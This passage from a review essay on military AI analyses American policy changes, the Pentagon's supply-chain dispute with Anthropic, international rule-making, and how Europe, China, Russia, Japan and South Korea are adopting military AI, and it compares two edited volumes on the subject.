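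The Australian government's policy for the responsible use of AI, which took effect in September 2024, exempted the defence portfolio. This supports Devitt and Copeland's view that defence needs its own framework.

### American policy and the Anthropic dispute

American policy on AI has not been steady enough to support an argument based on allies' trust. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI of nearly 40 pages, with a companion framework on governance and risk management. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* calls the memorandum the most comprehensive statement of American policy on the subject up to then. Three months later, Donald Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures regulating advanced AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports that two directives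 in June 2026 marked a return to caution, although both still aimed to speed up adoption. These changes do not show that the Pentagon abandoned its 2020 principles, but allies who want to align their rules with Washington's have had to follow two changes of direction in under two years.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that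 the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

Stanley-Lockman was right that a supplier's ethical objections could disrupt military access to civilian technology. The evidence here gives less support to her claim that a set of principles would reassure suppliers, since none of the five principles rules out either of the uses that worried Anthropic. The Pentagon also behaved as if it could manage without the company's goodwill, and it may be able to, since Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to supply models for its GenAI.mil platform. If those firms are adequate substitutes, access to technology doesn't depend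 on holding the moral high ground. Any damage is more likely to appear slowly, as engineers decide where to work.

Stanley-Lockman observed in a 2021 paper that American officials were only beginning to connect responsible AI with supply-chain risk, while France already worried about depending on foreign technology that it could not control. Five years later, in this dispute, the Pentagon applied the idea of supply-chain risk to an American company after the company had asked for ethical limits.

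### International rules

If the moral high ground brings influence, that influence should show in international rule-making. Harjani (2025), in *Military AI Governance in 2024*, finds that smaller states have led much of this work. The Netherlands and South Korea organised summits on responsible military AI from 2023 and sponsored the first resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which adopted it in November 2024. The United States and China both voted for it. The United States launched its own political declaration in 2023, but by January 2025 more countries had endorsed the document from the second summit, held in South Korea. So countries were willing to support rules on military AI, but the United States had no special influence over them.

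These documents are not binding. Talks on a treaty to govern lethal autonomous weapons had made little progress after almost a decade, because participants disagree about which systems count and whether to ban all of them or only those that cannot comply with the law of war. The talks operate by consensus, so any participant can block an agreement. Harjani thinks norms are worth having, but that limits are difficult to enforce without binding agreements.

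Liu (2024), in *Military AI Governance*, argues that the debate has focused on the wrong systems. Autonomous weapons attract the attention, partly because of the campaign against "killer robots", but armed forces are likely to make wider use of decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend actions to a human. Her main example is Israel's Lavender, which reportedly estimated how likely a person was to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Many observers wrongly described it as an autonomous weapon. A human still decided whether to attack, which in theory makes it easier to say who is responsible, but critics alleged that the officers merely approved the software's output. Others argue that such systems can protect civilians by helping commanders choose the means of attack and estimate the likely harm.

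The objection applies more to diplomacy than to the book. Stanley-Lockman complained in 2021 that autonomous weapons overshadowed other military AI, and deliberately left them out of her comparison of allies. The Australian Method also covers decision-support systems. Article 36 is less certain to cover them, because it applies only to a new weapon, means or method of warfare, and lawyers could disagree about whether software that recommends targets is any of these. If it is not, Australia's only binding check would not cover the kind of AI that Liu expects officers to use most.

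## National paths: Europe, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea

A defence ministry's plans and principles record what it intends, but its forces may do something else. The book's subtitle distinguishes strategies (what a state says it will do), capabilities (what it can field) and trajectories (where it is heading). In their introduction, Raska and Bitzinger promise to map the "varying trajectories" of military AI.

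A forecast based on the Russian drone maker Kronshtadt's publicity would have been about right on the country's direction but badly wrong on its capability. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study, the company began in 2021 to promote an uncrewed combat aircraft, the Grom, that would direct up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. In 2023 it brought in another firm to develop the swarm software, but in 2024 it had only a revised airframe to show. CSIS found no evidence that Russian forces ever used the swarm. Kronshtadt did supply them with the Orion, a large, conventionally piloted drone that Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Russia was nevertheless moving towards autonomous drones through other makers.

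### Europe

Soare begins her chapter by saying that AI, and the computing power, data, money and skills behind it, are driving a global revolution in military affairs. She thinks analysts often underestimate Europe's part in this. She then discusses Europe's low investment and dependence on others.

Soare had explained the lag in her 2021 commentary for RSIS. The European Union wanted "strategic autonomy", the ability to act alone when necessary, and hoped to lead the world in technologies such as AI. Soare thought its members used AI too cautiously for that, mostly to improve existing equipment and fill gaps. Her examples are SCORPION, which gives the French army new vehicles, and TEN, a German-Dutch battlefield communications network. Both were new versions of programmes at least ten years old.

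National fragmentation made matters worse. Among the 27 member states, only France had a defence-specific AI strategy, and Soare feared that countries would build systems that could not work together. Joint research might have prevented this incompatibility, but in 2019 spending on it was the lowest on record, at about 31% of its 2007 level. That figure covers all defence research and technology, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Equipment spending was rising at the same time, which suggests governments preferred buying finished products to developing them together.

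The complaint about cautious use is the weakest part of her case. *The Very Long Game* (2024), the larger collection edited by Heiko Borchert, Torben Schütz and Joseph Verbovszky, finds the same caution almost everywhere, and Lauren Kahn's chapter on the United States is titled "Risky Incrementalism". If the Americans also use AI mainly to improve what they already do, this habit cannot explain why Europe is behind them.

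Fragmentation is a better explanation, although more national strategies may not fix it. France is no longer alone in having one, since the Dutch defence ministry has a data science and AI strategy for 2023–2027. In the same collection's chapter on France, Kévin Martin and Lucie Liversain find that even the French ministry's efforts can appear "very fragmented", because the services, the procurement agency and new digital bodies all have different requirements.

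Investment also remains a problem. In January 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, admitted that the Union was "behind on investments" compared with the United States and China, though he said it was increasing them radically. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) describes two of the joint projects that the EU now funds. FaRADAI, which develops AI for military settings with little data, receives €18 million, and EU-GUARDIAN, which automates the response to cyber incidents, receives €13.5 million. This is the kind of cooperation Soare wanted, but on a small scale. The two grants together come to less than the roughly €50 million that *The Very Long Game* estimates Germany alone spends each year on AI-related defence software. No EU institution has the authority to track such systems once a project ends.

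Soare also noted that the EU and NATO had held only two exchanges on their AI strategies since 2018. The think tank GLOBSEC now sees "unmanaged decoupling" between them as the main risk. NATO wants its members' systems, including American ones, to work together, while the EU wants control over its own technology. Europe still depends on American cloud services, computing power and software, so the EU cannot get that control quickly.

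### China

Teeratanabodee (2022) explains in *Military AI Governance in East Asia* that China wants to reach a world-leading level in AI by 2030 and apply that progress to its armed forces, a change it calls "intelligentisation". Official plans like these encourage a simple view of Chinese military AI, in which the government decides it wants the technology, pays for it and receives a tool that makes its forces stronger.

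In *China's Evolving AI Development*, the book's chapter on China, Qi starts from the opposite view, that technology "is not an apolitical or amoral force". When technology changes, so do working practices, regulation, industrial networks, infrastructure and the meanings people attach to it, and he thinks this never happens smoothly.

This is a reason to expect a gap between what Chinese companies can build and what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can use. A headquarters that receives good targeting software still has to decide which officers may act on its recommendations, which units will share their data and who answers for mistakes, none of which shows up in counts of research papers and drones.

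The evidence mostly supports him. In his chapter for *The Very Long Game*, John Lee reports that most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones think the PLA is far from any revolutionary use of AI. It already applies AI to logistics, training simulations, wargames and weapons development, but it still struggles with institutional reform and with getting its services to fight together. Speakers at the workshop covered in RSIS's *AI and Regional Security Workshop* (2026) likewise stressed leadership, training and professionalism over technology. This evidence consists of opinions from experts outside the PLA, not measurements.

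China's policy on regulation also fits Qi's view that regulation is part of technological change. In December 2021 China submitted a paper to the United Nations on regulating military AI, its first move beyond civilian rules. Teeratanabodee thinks China wants a say in setting global standards. But participants at the 2026 workshop described China as wary of binding rules because of its competition with the United States.

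Lee points out that the Communist Party has authority over every social institution in China, including the PLA, and draws on a dynamic civilian economy for defence. A government with that much power can use technology as a tool more successfully than most, but its control has limits. CSIS finds that Russian developers build military applications on Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which anyone can download and adapt. The models' makers released them for general use, so it is hard to describe these Russian applications as the Chinese state using a tool.

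Qi's starting point, that the process is never smooth, is true of every country and compatible with almost any outcome. It is therefore more useful for deciding what to examine than for predicting whether the PLA will succeed.

### Russia

Vadim Kozyulin's chapter assesses the national AI strategy that Russia adopted in October 2019. The chapter is behind a paywall, but the strategy is public in English as CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). It sets goals for 2024 and 2030 that are meant to make Russia a leading AI power. German Gref, the head of the state-owned bank Sberbank, was one of the people behind it, which helps to explain why it is mainly a plan for the civilian economy. In an early assessment, the Carnegie Endowment (2020) said that Russia had "no chance" of catching up with the United States and China, though it could become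 a serious player and even lead in a few areas.

The government seems to have accepted this. It revised the strategy in February 2024, and CSIS reads the new version as prioritising practical applications over competition at the frontier. The targets are still ambitious. Russia wants to raise its computing capacity roughly fourteenfold by 2030 and increase the number of AI specialists graduating each year from 3,048 in 2022 to 15,500.

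In *Military AI Developments in Russia*, Bendett (2023) writes that over the previous decade AI had become central to the Russian armed forces' thinking about future wars, and that public discussion accelerated after the 2019 strategy. He was more sceptical about results in a later paper, CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024). The defence ministry had adopted a concept for AI-enabled weapons in July 2022, five months into the invasion of Ukraine, but Bendett found it hard to tell whether Russian forces had used any there. The war had exposed a wide gap between Russia's claims and its real capacity, and he expected a similar gap in AI. Sanctions had cut off suppliers, and many IT specialists had left the country.

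By 2026 there was stronger evidence of use. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2U drones found a computer powerful enough to run AI software, but none of the parts an operator would need to control the aircraft. CSIS concludes that the V2U is likely fully autonomous and that Russia has kept using it despite civilian casualties. The drones appear to choose their own targets and to coordinate in groups using visual markings. This matters more than the missing radio link, which proves little by itself because a cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without one. Much of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war, although CSIS also consulted foreign experts.

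Bendett reported in 2024 that Russian military thinkers expected machines to replace people eventually but insisted that humans must stay firmly in the loop for now. Kronshtadt promised more than it could deliver, but if CSIS is right, Russian practice has since moved ahead of doctrine, because the V2U does more on its own than the official position suggests.

The national strategy probably deserves only part of the credit. CSIS thinks that its practical focus has paid off on the battlefield, but the study's own cases point largely to other causes:

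- Volunteers designed the Molniya, a cheap attack drone of foam and plywood, in garage workshops. The state paid for mass production only after it had worked at the front.
- An operator of the Lancet, an attack drone, described a feature called "Ira" that guides the final approach. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that the manufacturer, ZALA Aero, uses in civilian drones to inspect energy facilities and spot fires.
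- American companies supplied more than half of the 705 AI-related components that CSIS identified in Russian drones. Chinese companies supplied less than 9%.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* argues that these imports contradict Vladimir Putin's demand for "sovereign" AI. It also notes that Russia ranked 31st of 83 countries in the 2024 Global AI Index, which covers AI investment, innovation and implementation. That ranking is a poor guide to Russia's ability to use AI in the war, because a drone needs only commercial chips and modest software to recognise vehicles.

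Russia is now centralising control of AI. In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. Closer control may help supply computing power, but it could also stifle the improvisation that produced the Molniya.

### Japan and South Korea

Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi's chapter compares Japan and South Korea, which are unusually well suited to comparison. Both are rich allies of the United States, feel threatened by North Korea, and have too few young people to fill their armed forces. If they still adopt AI at different speeds, something besides these shared pressures must also affect adoption.

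South Korea seems to have been bolder than Japan in its military use of AI. It began developing an armed sentry robot in 2006 and, according to Teeratanabodee, later installed several along the border with the North, where they could reportedly act autonomously. In 2021 it announced patrol robots that would run on rails along the border. Japan was meanwhile working with Hitachi on software to pick out suspicious ships, a useful but much less daring project. Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, finds that the South Korean military is now moving quickly from debate to deployment. Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, calls Japan's progress "modest and incremental". He cites his chapter in the book on the earlier period, when Japanese budgets set aside modest sums to study how AI might help with surveillance and command, uncrewed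 systems and cyber security.

Institutions and attitudes explain part of the difference. In *The Very Long Game*, Motohiro Tsuchiya writes that Japanese society, especially its universities, has been reluctant since 1945 to work on technology with military uses. Hinata-Yamaguchi also points to a cautious bureaucracy, a shortage of software engineers and doubts about whether Japan has the data centres and electricity that military AI will need. Youngwook Park, by contrast, describes a state-led national project in South Korea, where the science ministry helps pay for defence AI and the armed forces have chosen pilot units to try it out.

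But the two countries also differ in ways unrelated to culture. South Korea has a hostile army on its land border, and it plans to take over wartime command of its forces from the United States, which Choi counts among the main reasons for its interest in AI. The two countries' efforts are also hard to measure. Majumdar notes in *Smart forces*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, that neither government has said how much it intends to invest in defence AI. The comparison therefore makes institutions a plausible cause but does not isolate their effect.

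Japan has moved faster on rules than on equipment. Teeratanabodee complained in 2022 that Japan and South Korea had AI principles only for civilian use. In June 2025 Japan's Ministry of Defense issued a guideline for research and development. Under it, officials classify an AI-equipped system, review it on legal and policy grounds, and then review its technical risks. Hinata-Yamaguchi thinks the guideline has practical purposes as well as an ethical one, because it should reassure universities and companies that hesitate to work with the military, and allies who worry about Japan's information security after Chinese hacking of its defence networks. This is a clearer case of ethics serving strategy than the American one, though it is too early to say whether any partner has changed its mind. South Korea has been more active abroad, through the summits on responsible military AI. *Racing Ahead,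 Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, presents these summits as a pragmatic alternative to treaty talks.

Hinata-Yamaguchi argues that AI should support defence readiness but not become its main driver. He warns that adopting new technology without matching reforms to organisation, procedures and infrastructure could leave dangerous gaps in military capability. Raska similarly argues that organisation matters more than technology, and Japan's slow progress is some evidence for this.

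### How far the cases can be compared

The editors began commissioning chapters for *The Very Long Game* in 2022 and gave every author the same six headings. The summary below comes from Borchert's introduction.

| Heading | What each chapter examines | Main finding for the 25 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | How military ideas shape the use of AI | All keep to approaches that rely on data and human control |
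| Developing | Research priorities and projects | Most combine AI with uncrewed systems |
| Organising | Who is responsible for AI | Many created new bodies, but most gave the task to existing ones |
| Funding | What the state spends | No agreed definition of AI spending exists, so totals are hard to compare |
| Fielding and operating | What is in use | Uncrewed systems lead, followed by target detection and data analysis |
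| Training | Who learns to work with AI | About a third of the countries train only military personnel |

Borchert's survey of earlier research lists the Raska and Bitzinger volume among works that compare countries, and names the states it covers. He then says that most of the literature neglects how particular countries prepare to adopt AI. He had a reason to stress this gap, since he was introducing his own book as the remedy, but the chapters in the Raska and Bitzinger volume do lack a common set of questions.

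His most important finding is that most states use AI to improve existing practice rather than look for new ways to fight. Hamilton and Hepworth draw the same conclusion from the country studies in their review. This finding counts against the stronger versions of the AI wave thesis.

The common template also helps answer Raska and Bitzinger's question of which variables influence military AI adoption, because it rules out a plausible candidate, advanced digital government. Estonia is famous for its online public services, but its armed forces have been slow to adopt AI because they are sceptical of new technology and have more urgent gaps to fill. Borchert sees similar disappointments elsewhere and calls digitalisation a misleading indicator. This result would have been hard to reach from separate chapters on China, Russia and Japan.

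Borchert admits, however, that his template-based summary may treat a single project as if it were a national priority. The summary also describes the position in late 2023 and early 2024, and parts of it are already out of date. He found that no state had given up the principle of human control, and thought that relaxing it could change the nature of competition in military AI. Russia appears to have since relaxed it in at least one system, the V2U drone. Ukraine has claimed that AI guided some of its drones after they lost contact with their operators in Operation Spider's Web, its June 2025 attack on Russian airfields.

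The volume's chapters follow no template, so each can be organised around its subject. Soare could treat Europe as a region, where the main problem is how states work together. A template with six headings per country would have scattered that problem across a dozen chapters, and it would not have suited the EU, which has no army of its own to equip or train. Qi could question the idea of technology that a template takes for granted, and Russia could have two chapters. The drawback is that when a chapter leaves out funding or training, readers cannot tell whether the country neglected it or the author just didn't cover it.
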